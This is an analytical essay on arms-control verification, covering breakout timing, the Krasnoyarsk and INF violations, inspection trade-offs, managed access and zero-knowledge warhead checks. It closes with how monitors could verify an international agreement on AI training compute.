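### The timing test

The definitions of adequate and effective verification share a test that one can write as a sum:

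detection time + response time < breakout time

Detection time runs from the start of the violation until the other side discovers it. Response time covers deciding what to do and doing it. Breakout time is the time a violator needs to turn cheating into an advantage that matters.

Suppose a treaty allows two countries 500 missiles each, and 200 extra would give either one a serious advantage. A violator can secretly build ten a month, so its breakout time is 20 months. Its rival's monitoring has a 10 percent chance of discovering the program each month, so detection takes ten months on average. The rival then needs three months to decide on a response and twelve to build more missiles. The total is 25 months, which is longer than the breakout time, so the monitoring fails the test.

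The rival could pass without improving its monitoring. If it kept a production line ready and could build the missiles in six months, the average total would fall to 19 months. It would still have to discover the program within the first eleven months to finish in time, and its chance of doing so is 69 percent. If it also doubled its monthly chance of discovery to 20 percent, that figure would rise to 91 percent.

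Negotiators can also lengthen the breakout time by limiting whatever takes longest to build. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 did this for missile defenses, according to *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018). A country could make interceptors and launchers in secret and deploy them fairly quickly, but the large radars needed to guide a nationwide defense took the Soviets about five to seven years to build and were too big to hide from satellites. The treaty restricted where each side could put these radars, which was supposed to give the other side years of warning.

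The calculation is hard to apply because people can disagree about every number in it, and nobody has a reliable estimate of the breakout time for advanced AI. The hardest part may be deciding how large an advantage must be to matter.

### Who decides how much is enough

Nancy Gallagher argues in her 1999 book *The Politics of Verification* that technical analysis cannot determine what level of verification is adequate. People who disagree about a rival's intentions, or about whether an agreement is worth having, will also disagree about how much verification it needs. An adequate system is therefore a political settlement with enough support both within each country and between the parties.

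The test-ban talks fit this account. In 1958 an American panel under the physicist Hans Bethe studied whether the United States could monitor a ban. It also concluded that the political benefits would be large and the risks small, though it included no diplomats or political scientists. Its opponents soon attacked it for going beyond its expertise and for ignoring deliberate evasion. Richards and Zavales think that such panels run into trouble when they move from measuring what a monitoring system can do to judging whether it is acceptable, which is "ultimately a political question."

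Some people who demand more verification don't want an agreement at all. Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator at the first SALT talks, wrote that Nixon had told him to bring up on-site inspection if the Soviets proposed banning missiles with several independently aimed warheads. Smith thought Nixon must have known that Moscow would almost certainly refuse inspections. Better monitoring technology would not have produced a settlement in that case.

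Technical facts still matter if Gallagher is right. If the Americans had known in 1963 how few Soviet earthquakes resembled nuclear tests, some might have accepted fewer inspections. The facts can show that a proposed settlement is foolish or that one side's fears are exaggerated, but they can't settle how much risk a senator should accept.

In his work for SIPRI, Krass drew on an analysis that divided American opinion on treaty violations into three schools. The "substantive" school worried only about violations that mattered militarily. The "legalistic" school considered every violation important, because a treaty was a contract. The "metaphysical" school assumed that the Soviets were cheating and liked to say that "we have never found anything that the Soviets have successfully hidden." Krass pointed out that this is true by definition and would be just as true of a country that had hidden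 nothing.

He thought the disagreement was really about military doctrine. If nuclear weapons serve only to deter a nuclear attack, a country that can always retaliate can tolerate quite large changes in the balance and needs to detect only very large violations. Someone who thinks a small lead in weapons gives a country political power will want to detect much smaller violations.

Krass did not think mathematics could determine how much uncertainty a government should accept. Analysts can calculate the chance that a network of seismometers will detect a given explosion, but they can't calculate how much a treaty reduces the risk of war. They also can't say whether the network should have a 90 percent chance of detecting a test, to reassure the monitoring country, or whether 30 percent would be enough to deter a violator.

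His example is a proposed ban on making uranium and plutonium for weapons. Its advocates considered verification adequate if it could detect secret production equal to 10 percent of the American stockpile over ten years. A violator could produce about 1 percent a year, or 6.5 tonnes of highly enriched uranium or one tonne of plutonium, without being reliably detected. This was trivial compared with the existing arsenals, but Krass calculated it was enough for at least 1,000 weapons a year. The IAEA's significant quantities give only about 260 weapons from the uranium, or 125 from the plutonium. No president would want to defend even those figures, and Brown thought a president who called such a system adequate would probably end up on the front page of the *New York Times*.

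Krass concluded that the question of how much verification is enough has no general answer. He still preferred the substantive school, because a government that looks for militarily significant violations has fewer ambiguous details to argue about. This is sensible, but it doesn't solve Brown's political problem, because a public that hears about 1,000 secret weapons may not be reassured to learn that its own country has many thousands.

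### The case for strict standards

Supporters of strict standards argue, with good reason, that small violations matter. They can add up, and a government that ignores them may lead its rival to expect that it will ignore larger ones too.

Koch and colleagues' best example is probably Germany's evasion of the Treaty of Versailles, which limited the country's armed forces after the First World War. In the 1920s, German officers and manufacturers designed submarines for other countries, trained pilots in the Soviet Union, and developed tanks under civilian cover. The British considered most of these violations unimportant, and individually many of them were. Few people understood that the army was laying the foundation for a much larger force. The Allied inspectors left in January 1927 with many questions unresolved, and Hitler built on that foundation after 1933. Governments that judged each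 violation only by its military significance would have missed the pattern.

Shearer makes a different argument for strictness, that accepting weak verification left the SALT negotiators with limits that encouraged more dangerous weapons. Because the agreements relied on satellites, they counted missile launchers instead of warheads, which gave each side an incentive to put as many warheads as possible on every missile. A missile with ten warheads is a tempting target, since an attacker may be able to destroy all ten with one or two of its own. Inspectors who could count warheads would have made a better limit possible.

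Koch and colleagues recommend that governments "verify but still don't trust," keep their verification rights even when relations improve, and decide in advance how they would respond to the most likely violations. They favor refusing agreements that don't serve the national interest. Their evidence is four cases in which a country broke its obligations, which they admit might be called a skewed sample. These cases can show how violations develop, but not how often strict verification prevents them or how often a looser agreement works well.

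Strictness also has drawbacks, including the extra false alarms that come from checking every provision. Krass also noticed that the legalistic school treated a treaty as a contract, yet its members often assumed that the Soviets were guilty, which no court would do to a party to a contract.

Much of this disagreement disappears if a government separates detection from response. It can record every small violation and look for a pattern, while treating each one as a matter for discussion, as Schelling and Halperin proposed. Baker's 1992 definition allows this approach, which would have addressed the German problem if somebody had been prepared to act once the pattern became clear.

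### An attempt to score verification

Wan, Miars and colleagues, in *Trust but Quantify*, tried to find out whether governments demand stronger verification for more dangerous weapons. During a two-day research event in April 2026 that used data from Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre, they scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100. The score combines the number of verification mechanisms, the depth of access, the independence of the inspectors, whether inspections start automatically, provisions for national technical means, and how many phases of a weapon's life the mechanisms cover. Some of the results were:

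| Agreement | Score |
|---|---|
| START I | 58.69 |
| New START | 56.84 |
| INF Treaty | 53.74 |
| Iran nuclear deal (2015) | 48.82 |
| Open Skies Treaty | 36.47 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.82 |
| Antarctic Treaty | 17.35 |
| Seabed Treaty | 13.82 |

Agreements on high-risk weapons scored 13.97 points higher on average than those on low-risk ones. But the convention banning biological weapons, which are extremely dangerous, scored near the bottom, while Open Skies, which lets countries fly unarmed observation planes over one another, scored above the high-risk average. The team thinks political conditions during the negotiations mattered more than the danger of the weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union could each demand a lot from the other, whereas agreements among many countries tended to have weaker verification.

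The scores depend on weights that the team chose. The number of mechanisms and the depth of access each count for 2.0, while automatic inspections and phase coverage each count for 1.5. National technical means and the independence of inspectors count for less. Someone who thinks satellites provided most of the verification under New START could reasonably choose other weights, and the team's online tool lets users change them.

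A more basic problem is that the score measures what an agreement provides for, not how well it works. The Antarctic Treaty scores only 17.35, although it lets its members inspect any station on the continent at any time, a right the Soviet Union and the United States never obtained over each other's territory. The four highest-scoring agreements have all expired or collapsed, while the three lowest-scoring are still in force. Strong verification probably didn't cause the collapses. Governments tend to demand it for weapons they care about, which are also the weapons they are most tempted to keep. Members can also violate an agreement that stays in force, as the Soviet Union did by running a large biological weapons program while it belonged to the Biological Weapons Convention.

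Wan and colleagues infer that AI agreements will more easily include reporting requirements and inspections triggered by particular events than deep access to systems or training data. This may be right, but it is a political forecast that the scores don't test.

### After detection

In "After Detection—What?" (*Foreign Affairs*, January 1961), Fred Iklé, a strategist who later ran the U.S. arms-control agency, argued that a government tempted to cheat would care less about whether its rival noticed than about how the rival would respond. The injured country has to believe the evidence, agree on a response, and pay for it, and a democracy may find reasons to avoid all three.

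Hitler's rearmament shows how little detection can accomplish. In March 1935 he renounced the Versailles limits publicly, so discovering the violation required no inspectors. Britain soon signed an agreement allowing him a navy about a third the size of its own. According to Koch and colleagues, the violator cared more about the outcome than the enforcers did in three of their four cases, and they think this difference may be the most important cause of noncompliance.

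Many treaties set up a consultative commission, which meets in private, as the first step after detection. The ABM Treaty's Standing Consultative Commission could discuss ambiguous situations, receive information a party volunteered, and consider unintended interference with satellites or other national technical means. Krass, in his conclusion for SIPRI, thought governments should not make formal charges until such a commission had been given every chance to resolve the problem. If it failed, diplomats or even armed forces would have to deal with it. A commission is well suited to resolving misunderstandings and technical slips, but it has no power over a government that has decided to break the rules.

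### The Krasnoyarsk radar and the missile that ended the INF Treaty

Two violations by Moscow, about thirty years apart, show how much the answer to Iklé's question can vary. The Soviet Union built an illegal radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, and eventually tore it down. Russia later built a banned cruise missile and kept it, and the treaty that banned it ended.

The evidence was much easier to see at Krasnoyarsk. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward. The Krasnoyarsk radar was more than 700 kilometers from the nearest border and faced northeast. One of its buildings was designed to be 270 feet tall. American intelligence found it in July 1983, a year or more after construction had probably begun. The Soviets said it was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty permitted, but its design and position suited that purpose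 badly, and even critics of Reagan's policy were not convinced by the explanation.

The INF Treaty of 1987 banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. Inspections under the treaty ended in 2001, and in July 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which it later identified as the 9M729. Photographs alone couldn't prove the violation because they don't show how far a missile flies. Dan Coats, the director of national intelligence, said in 2018 that Russia had tested the missile well beyond 500 kilometers from a fixed launcher and to shorter distances from a mobile one. The treaty allowed long-range tests from a fixed launcher if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft, so each set of tests could look legal unless Washington knew that both used the same missile.

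Consultation failed to resolve either case at first. The United States raised the radar in the Standing Consultative Commission within months. The Soviets answered that nobody could judge its purpose until it was operating, but by then the years of warning the treaty was supposed to provide would have been lost. From 1985 foreign ministers and presidents took over the discussion. The Soviets offered to stop construction if the United States stopped work on its radars in Greenland and England. Later they offered to remove the equipment in exchange for a promise not to withdraw from the treaty, and then to turn the site into an international space center. The United States insisted that they dismantle the radar.

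The United States raised the issue of the cruise missile with Russia privately in 2013. For several years, Russia said it didn't know which missile the Americans meant, while Washington withheld details to protect its intelligence sources. The INF Treaty's commission met in 2016, for the first time in 13 years, and again in 2017. In January 2019, Russia displayed a launcher and a missile canister to foreign military attachés and said the missile's range was 480 kilometers. The United States and most of its allies stayed away because a stationary display could not show how far the missile could fly.

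Washington's material response to the Krasnoyarsk radar was weak. In May 1986, Reagan announced that the United States would no longer be bound by the unratified SALT II limits. He also continued his existing weapons programs and sped up a new cruise missile, but Koch and colleagues found no response aimed specifically at the radar. In March 1987, Reagan called compliance with past agreements "an essential prerequisite" for new ones, but nine months later he signed the INF Treaty with the radar still standing. He and his successor, George H. W. Bush, applied this condition more consistently to the treaty on long-range missiles that became START I, refusing to conclude it until Moscow dealt with the radar.

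In the INF case, the United States complained privately and publicly for years. In 2017 it restricted trade with two Russian companies involved in the missile program and began research on a missile of its own. NATO's foreign ministers declared Russia in violation in December 2018, and Washington gave Moscow 60 days to return to compliance. It then announced its withdrawal, which took effect on 2 August 2019. The threat to withdraw had little force, because President Putin had complained since 2007 that the treaty bound Russia while its neighbors were free to build such missiles.

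Mikhail Gorbachev, by contrast, wanted better relations with the West and lower military spending, and the radar stood in the way of both. In September 1989 he agreed without conditions to dismantle it. By early 1993 workers had cut the taller building from 19 stories to five, and the United States had agreed to let the Russians turn the remains into a furniture factory.

Koch and colleagues mostly credit American persistence, though they acknowledge that the Soviet Union might have resisted longer without Gorbachev. The two causes are hard to separate. Reagan's government made the same demand before and after Gorbachev came to power, and for six years it received only counteroffers. But if it had accepted one, Gorbachev would have had no reason to demolish the buildings.

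Neither case suggests that better monitoring would have prevented the violation. Former Soviet officials said they chose Krasnoyarsk because permafrost at a legal site farther north would have made construction difficult and expensive. They expected the Americans to find the radar and treat it as a minor technical matter. Detection was almost certain, but it didn't deter them because they expected to lose almost nothing. Some Pentagon officials suspected that the Soviets had chosen the site to help run a nationwide missile defense, but even in that case the Soviets would have known they couldn't hide a building of that size.

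The timing test gives a different result in each case. The United States found the radar years before it could have operated, and Moscow would still have needed to build the rest of a missile defense, so Washington had plenty of time to respond. Russia put the cruise missile into service during the roughly ten years between its first tests and the American withdrawal from the treaty. It is less clear whether this gave Russia a significant advantage, since it could already launch missiles of similar range from ships and aircraft, which the treaty did not restrict. After the treaty ended, Russia promised not to deploy ground-launched missiles of this range unless the United States did so first, though NATO maintained that Russia already had. In August 2025, Russia said it no longer felt bound by the promise.

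## How inspection can expose military and commercial secrets

When a government refuses to admit inspectors, outsiders cannot tell from the refusal alone whether it is cheating or is complying but wants to protect other secrets at the same sites.

Information that helps a rival check compliance often helps it prepare for war as well. Krass's study for SIPRI gives missile telemetry as an example. American analysts needed it to work out a Soviet missile's throw-weight, the load it could carry, which SALT II limited. Soviet negotiators held that verification should gather no more than a treaty required, but the same signals also helped analysts estimate the missile's accuracy, which SALT II did not limit and which mattered greatly to military planners.

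In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that this overlap is the main obstacle to arms control. Arms races are expensive, and two governments could in principle save money by agreeing on whatever outcome a race would produce. They seldom do, and fear of secret cheating doesn't fully explain why, because a government could dispel that fear by giving its rival enough access. Coe and Vaynman built a model to find out what stops governments from giving that access.

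### When no level of access works

In the model, one government (the host) can arm, and the other (the inspecting government) can respond by attacking or by arming too. In each round, the inspecting government attacks, arms, or offers terms for settling their disputes. The host decides whether to allow monitoring and whether to accept the offer. If it accepts, it then decides whether to secretly invest in weapons.

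An investment costs k and succeeds with probability λ. The host reveals a success at once because it wants to use its new strength in bargaining. If the investment fails, the inspecting government still detects it with probability d, which is higher when the host is open. The model has no false alarms.

Without a deal, the host stays closed and arms, and the inspecting government tolerates this, races or attacks. A deal avoids these costs and so creates a saving, S, from which the inspecting government can reward compliance. The host will comply if

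δ[λ + (1 − λ)d]S ≥ δλA − k

A is the advantage of being newly armed over being caught and punished, and δ is slightly below 1 because both parties value future benefits less than present ones. The left side is what the host expects to lose by cheating, because the reward ends if the program succeeds, or if it fails and is detected. The right side is what the host expects to gain, after paying for the program.

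As an invented example, suppose the two governments are dividing something worth 100. If they fought now, the inspecting government would get 65, the host would get 30, and the fighting would destroy the other 5. A newly armed host could get 60. So S is 5 and A is 30. If k is 1, λ is 10 percent and δ is 0.9, the detection probability has to be at least 31 percent. If a newly armed host could get 70, the detection probability would have to be at least 53 percent. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency requirement.

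They also identify a security requirement. Monitoring may give the inspecting government information that would help it win a conflict, and if that information is valuable enough, the government will prefer conflict to keeping the deal. In the example, the host could throw the inspectors out and start arming, which would be worth about 32 to it, so any deal has to give it at least that much. This leaves at most 68 for the inspecting government. Conflict with a closed host is worth 65 to the inspecting government, so if monitoring raises that value by more than about 3, it will do better to break the deal.

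The following table applies both requirements to four invented levels of access, assuming that whatever advantage the inspecting government gains in a conflict, the host loses:

| Access | Detection probability | Detection needed | Advantage exposed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites only | 15 percent | 31 percent | 0 | Too little detection |
| Visits to declared sites | 25 percent | 35 percent | 2 | Too little detection |
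| Visits anywhere | 60 percent | 49 percent | 8 | Unsafe for the host |
| Visits anywhere, with secrets shielded | 50 percent | 35 percent | 2 | Deal possible |

If only the first three levels are available, there is no deal. The host would comply under the third level, but it can't accept that much access because it knows the inspecting government would exploit what its inspectors learned. A deal becomes possible only if someone finds a way to hide the secrets without hiding too many violations.

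In the model, a deal is always possible if monitoring reveals only whether the host is cheating, however tempting cheating is. With perfect monitoring, a host that cheated would be no better off militarily than it would have been without an agreement, because its rival would see the weapons program at once and respond as it would have without a deal. Both sides would therefore prefer a deal that saved them the expense of the weapons program and the response to it.

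This result assumes that enough access can make detection almost certain, which is a strong assumption when nobody can rule out an undeclared site. Coe and Vaynman reply that inspectors with the right to go anywhere without notice could come close to certain detection, and that a deal never requires perfect detection. They concede that false alarms would make a deal harder to sustain. In their appendix, they extend the model to two governments that can both arm and inspect, and find that a severe conflict between transparency and security on either side is enough to prevent a deal.

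### Iraq, the interwar conferences and the Cold War

By 1996, Saddam Hussein's government in Iraq had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programs, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still kept obstructing inspectors. The United States was trying to organize Saddam's overthrow at the time, and the CIA infiltrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters.

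In Iraq, the sites that most needed inspection were also the most dangerous for Saddam to open. He lived in palaces large enough to hide weapons work. The Special Security Office, which was responsible for concealing the weapons programs, also protected him personally. Almost all the inspections that Iraq obstructed involved places like these, and in captured recordings Saddam's officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and in 2003 the United States invaded.

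The Iraq case supports the claim that inspection can threaten a government that is complying. It fits the formal model less well, because the model assumes that each side knows what the other stands to lose. Coe and Vaynman write that American officials were largely unaware of how seriously Iraq took the danger. Had they understood it, they might have read the obstruction differently, so misunderstanding may have contributed to the war as much as the trade-off did. Coe and Vaynman also argue that inspectors could have settled whether Iraq still had the weapons, citing the Iraq Survey Group, which established that they were gone. But the group worked after the invasion, when no Iraqi government remained to refuse it access.

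Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could track them, and the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 included no inspections. Armies and air forces were different because countries could quickly put conscripts and commercial aircraft factories to military use. France insisted on inspections, but Britain resisted them because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low. The head of the Admiralty worried about exposing the "bareness of the cupboard" to France, which relied on a British promise to defend it against Germany.

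Coe and Vaynman argue that inspection could have worked, because the Allies had used it to enforce the limits on Germany's forces after 1918. This is generous, given how much rearmament German officers hid from those inspectors. Their evidence is better on why governments limited battleships. In the conference transcripts and internal papers they examined, they found little support for the idea that governments did so because they considered battleships offensive weapons. The governments argued about which weapons were offensive and could not agree.

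Both superpowers recognized early in the Cold War that inspections could expose their secrets. A 1951 CIA report warned that more thorough inspections would make Soviet concealment harder but increase the risk of exposing American secrets. In the early 1980s, during negotiations over intermediate-range missiles, the United States proposed inspections of almost any missile-related site at any time. It later realized that it could not accept its own proposal, because Soviet inspectors would have had the same rights in American factories. From 1986 it sought access to only one production plant, with a sensor at the exit that could identify a banned missile without revealing the technical details of permitted ones.

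The Soviet leadership also changed its mind about inspections. It concluded that its generals opposed them mainly to hide waste and incompetence, and that exposing these would be embarrassing but would not alter the balance of power. Coe and Vaynman take this as evidence that a milder trade-off made the treaty possible. It is also plausible that Gorbachev was more willing to judge the risks acceptable because he wanted an agreement. When the evidence is what politicians said, it is hard to separate the severity of the trade-off from the politics.

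Politics can also prevent a deal before anyone discusses inspectors. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* points out that both sides must first be seriously open to an agreement. According to New Books Network's summary, Vaynman's 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement* argues that uncertainty caused by leadership changes or social unrest can make arms control possible.

The three arms races were important cases, accounting for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. But that figure doesn't measure how much of the spending the trade-off caused, and three cases chosen for their variety can't establish how often the trade-off is decisive elsewhere.

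### Why missile silos are easier than biotechnology

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) try to explain why the trade-off is worse for some technologies than others. Almost every military technology has a civilian counterpart, so the label "dual use" does little to predict how hard a technology will be to control. They use two variables instead.

Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. It depends on what the object looks like, how factories make it, how armed forces deploy it, and how quickly a civilian version can become a weapon. Inspectors need more access when the two uses are hard to distinguish. Integration is how widely armed forces and civilian industry use the technology. The more widely they use it, the more a given level of access reveals about other weapons and products.

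They classified 24 weapon technologies, some of which changed category over time, giving 29 cases:

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles since 1970: few technical obstacles to agreement | Warships, combat aircraft, artillery: agreements with limited inspections or none |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Nuclear material, chemical weapons: agreements with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, recent drones, modern biotechnology: almost no agreements |

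Missile silos are large, fixed structures with a single purpose, so a rival can count them by satellite without learning much about the host's tanks or chemical industry. But a fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. To learn which, an inspector may have to examine its contents and records, and may see a company's most valuable processes while doing so.

Missiles used to be harder to distinguish from space rockets. When the superpowers discussed a freeze on missiles in 1964, the Soviet Union was using the same boosters and launch sites for its space program. The United States wanted to inspect both programs, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s, space rockets had grown larger and still stood on well-known launch pads, while military missiles had moved into silos. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and the SALT agreements followed. Vaynman and Volpe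 attribute this to the change in the rockets, whereas Coe and Vaynman had attributed it to better satellites. Both changes happened within a few years, so it is hard to tell from this history which mattered more.

By the 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage one. During talks on banning anti-satellite weapons, the Soviets repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle, and the Americans struggled to find a way to prove it was harmless. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that the inspections needed to verify a ban could expose too much about American military and civilian satellites. Three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989 failed.

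Vaynman and Volpe use the term "dead zone" for technologies that have many uses and whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. Their results support the idea, but only five of the 29 cases fall in that category, and they judged both variables themselves. They also count the Biological Weapons Convention as support because it is badly flawed, although under their theory we would expect no agreement at all. They try to isolate the effect of technology by holding politics constant, but politics always varies in real negotiations.

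They also expect military uses of AI to fall in the dead zone, because an inspector might have to examine an algorithm to learn its purpose. War on the Rocks places the computing clusters that train advanced models between silos and fermenters, because the clusters are large industrial installations but can serve many purposes.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention created no inspectorate. It bans weapons but lets countries keep dangerous microbes for peaceful purposes, such as making vaccines or studying defenses against disease, so an inspector who found anthrax in a vaccine plant would not have proved a violation. The plant could also quickly grow a larger quantity from a small sample, so a violator might not need a stockpile that inspectors could find.

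Thorough inspections would reveal a good deal to competitors and enemies. Competitors could learn the details of a strain or process that a company had spent years developing. A military laboratory's defensive research might show enemies which diseases its country could not yet protect its soldiers against.

From 1995 to 2001, members negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations and visits. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch violators and would put biodefense work and business secrets at risk. In its view, the draft met neither the transparency requirement nor the security requirement. War on the Rocks also mentions disputes over export controls, which better instruments would not have resolved. Some developing countries wanted easier access to biological technology, while the United States and its allies wanted to keep their restrictions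 on sales.

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 suggests that technology alone didn't determine whether a treaty got inspectors. Civilian industry uses chemicals at least as widely as it uses microbes, and many ingredients of chemical weapons have ordinary uses. Chemical companies wanted to protect their trade secrets and, according to Vaynman and Volpe, pressed for limits on the inspections. The convention nonetheless has a permanent inspectorate. One reason may be that armies need chemical weapons by the ton, which makes a militarily useful program harder to hide than a biological one. But governments also wanted the inspectorate enough to negotiate rules that industry could accept.

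Members of the Biological Weapons Convention are still discussing verification. A working group whose seven subjects include compliance and verification will report to a review conference in 2027. When the group met in August 2026, it made progress on a body to review new science, but members remained divided over controls on transfers of biological materials and technology. By then it had five negotiating days left, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026).

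### Managed access

One way to ease the trade-off is to give access to a neutral organization that reports only whether the host is complying. The host has to trust that organization to keep its secrets, and the rival has to trust it to report what it finds. After the CIA's penetration of the inspection teams in Iraq, a host has reason to doubt that its secrets will be kept. War on the Rocks therefore proposes a stricter standard called filterability, which would let the host check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on.

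Managed access lets the host of an on-site inspection shield secrets unrelated to compliance. New START inspectors, for example, counted reentry vehicles under covers that hid the vehicles' design.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has detailed rules for managed access during a challenge inspection, which one member can request if it suspects another of cheating. The host may put away sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers, and limit chemical analysis to whether particular banned substances are present. It may have the inspectors choose some rooms at random instead of visiting them all. If the host keeps inspectors away from something, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy them another way, perhaps by letting them measure a covered machine to see whether it is the wrong size to be the suspected reactor.

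The inspectors still learn the layout of the site and roughly what happens there. They also have to accept that whatever the host has covered has nothing to do with the treaty, or find enough other evidence to make this believable. The host can wait up to 108 hours after the team arrives in the country before letting them inside the site's perimeter. The host probably could not dispose of a large chemical stockpile in four and a half days without leaving traces, but it could clean a small laboratory.

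Managed access has been used more than any of the more technical remedies. The chemical weapons inspectorate has made thousands of routine visits to industrial plants under rules to protect confidential information. However, no government requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. Countries have rehearsed challenge inspections, but a rehearsal can't show how a host would behave if it were hiding a real violation.

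### Information barriers

The radiation from a warhead's plutonium can reveal how much plutonium the warhead contains and something about its design, so even a detector outside the casing may expose too much. An information barrier replaces the inspector's judgment with a machine that measures a secret object and displays only a yes or no. It is most useful for warheads, which inspectors can't examine directly.

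Before using the device, the two countries agree on what would count as a warhead. They might require that the object contain more than a certain mass of weapons-grade plutonium. The host then places a closed container holding the warhead beside the detector. A computer sealed inside the device compares the measurements with the agreed limits, turns on a green or red light, and erases the data.

Yes-or-no answers can reveal a lot if inspectors can keep changing the question. If they could choose a new mass limit after each measurement, each answer would halve the range of possible masses, and ten answers would narrow it to about a thousandth of its original size. The parties therefore have to fix the limits in advance.

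Each country also has reason to distrust the device. The host fears that it secretly stores the measurements, while the inspectors fear that it contains a hidden switch that turns the light green for anything. If the host builds ten devices, the inspectors can choose one at random to use and take the others apart. If the host had rigged only one, there would be a 10 percent chance that the inspectors used it. If it had rigged several, the inspectors would take apart at least one of them, but they might still miss a tiny change to a computer chip. They can't take home the device they used, because it might have stored secret measurements.

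A green light also does not prove that the inspected object is a warhead. Any sufficiently large piece of weapons-grade plutonium could pass the test, so a host could present plutonium from storage and keep the warhead.

American scientists demonstrated such a device to Russian officials at Los Alamos in August 2000, using a real plutonium component from a weapon. Britain and Norway later built one together, and in 2009 they rehearsed dismantling a mock warhead, with radioactive cobalt in place of plutonium. These tests showed that the measurements can work behind a barrier, but not that two hostile governments would trust the same device. No treaty has yet used one to confirm that an object is a warhead.

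### Zero-knowledge checks of warheads

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Computer scientists invented these proofs for mathematical statements. In 2014 the physicists Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston and the computer scientist Boaz Barak proposed a physical version for warheads, which would show that two objects are the same without showing what either looks like. AI researchers have proposed attestation and other computing tools for a similar purpose.

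In one method, a beam of neutrons passes through a warhead and hits a grid of detectors behind it. More neutrons get through some parts than others, so the counts would normally form a picture of the design. To prevent this, the host secretly preloads each detector with the count needed to bring them all to the same total. If 300 neutrons should pass through one spot and 650 through another, the host preloads those detectors with 700 and 350. After the test, every detector in the grid reads about 1,000, so the inspectors see a blank picture.

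If the host substitutes a fake that lets 400 neutrons through the first spot, the detector there will read about 1,100. Random variation in a count of 1,000 is usually around 32, so an excess of 100 stands out.

The host might still try to cheat by preloading the detectors to match the fake. To prevent this, the host must prepare two sets of detectors, and the inspectors choose at random which set to use with a warhead already accepted as genuine and which to use with the object under test. If the host has matched one set to the fake, there is a 50 percent chance that the inspectors will put it behind the genuine warhead and see that something is wrong. After five independent repetitions, the host's chance of going undetected is about 3 percent.

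The inspectors learn almost nothing if the objects match, but they must be confident that the first warhead is genuine. They could choose it at random from a deployed missile, assuming that a country would not arm its missiles with fakes, and then seal it and keep it under watch. The risk for the host is that an honest mistake, such as mounting one warhead at a slight angle, could make two genuine warheads appear not to match. The differences may then form a partial picture of the design that the method is supposed to protect.

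The original proposal relied on computer simulations. In 2016 Goldston, Glaser and their colleagues reported a laboratory test using two-inch cubes of aluminum and steel in various arrangements. The method detected changes in the arrangement without revealing the arrangement itself. This was a good result for an early experiment, but the cubes were much simpler than a warhead and nobody involved was trying to cheat.

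Like New START's inspections, zero-knowledge checks and information barriers cover only the weapons that the host declares.

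## What monitors could observe under an AI agreement

Developers train an advanced AI model by running an enormous number of arithmetic operations on thousands of specialized chips, usually in large data centers. These operations adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Negotiators can count and limit the total number of operations, called training compute, although it is becoming a less reliable proxy for what a model can do.

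War on the Rocks describes a demanding AI agreement between the United States and China. Each government would have to declare in advance any training run above a set amount of compute and let monitors follow it. National law would require laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large computing clusters to keep records that are hard to alter. A jointly run secretariat would compare these records with chip inventories and other evidence, and ask for managed access if they did not match. The agreement would give each side warning of what the other was building, without capping either side's AI.

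### Claims that monitors can check

No instrument can directly measure compliance with such a rule. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper written mostly at the research organization RAND, divides the problem into declared and undeclared uses of compute. For declared uses, monitors have to confirm that the developer produced the model as claimed and that the model has the properties the rules require. For undeclared uses, they have to confirm that the operators of known data centers have accounted for all the work done there, and that nobody has a hidden data center or a large scattered collection of chips.

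Under the reference agreement, a government would in effect be making four claims:

| Subject | The government's claim | What would make it false |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | The inventory lists all our AI chips | Chips missing from the inventory |
| Sites | All these chips are at declared sites | A hidden data center, or chips moved elsewhere |
| Workloads | Our records cover all the chips' work | A large training run recorded as something else |
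| Models | This model came from this declared run | A model trained elsewhere or altered later |

Monitors can disprove the claims about chips and sites but never quite prove them, as with claims about undeclared missiles. They can come much closer to proving a claim about a particular workload or model, because it concerns something that has happened and left records.

All four claims have to hold at once. A country that cannot hide chips might misreport what the chips are used for, or divide a run among several companies so that no single part reaches the threshold. Monitors can also use one claim to check another. If a company offers customers a powerful new model that no declared run could have produced, somebody trained it without declaring the run, though this check works only for models that outsiders can see.

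### How much compute could go missing

The compute in a training run is the number of chips multiplied by their speed, the share of that speed they achieve, and the time. Take 10,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume they achieve 40 percent of this. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, which gives

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3 × 10^25 FLOP

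For comparison, the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP.

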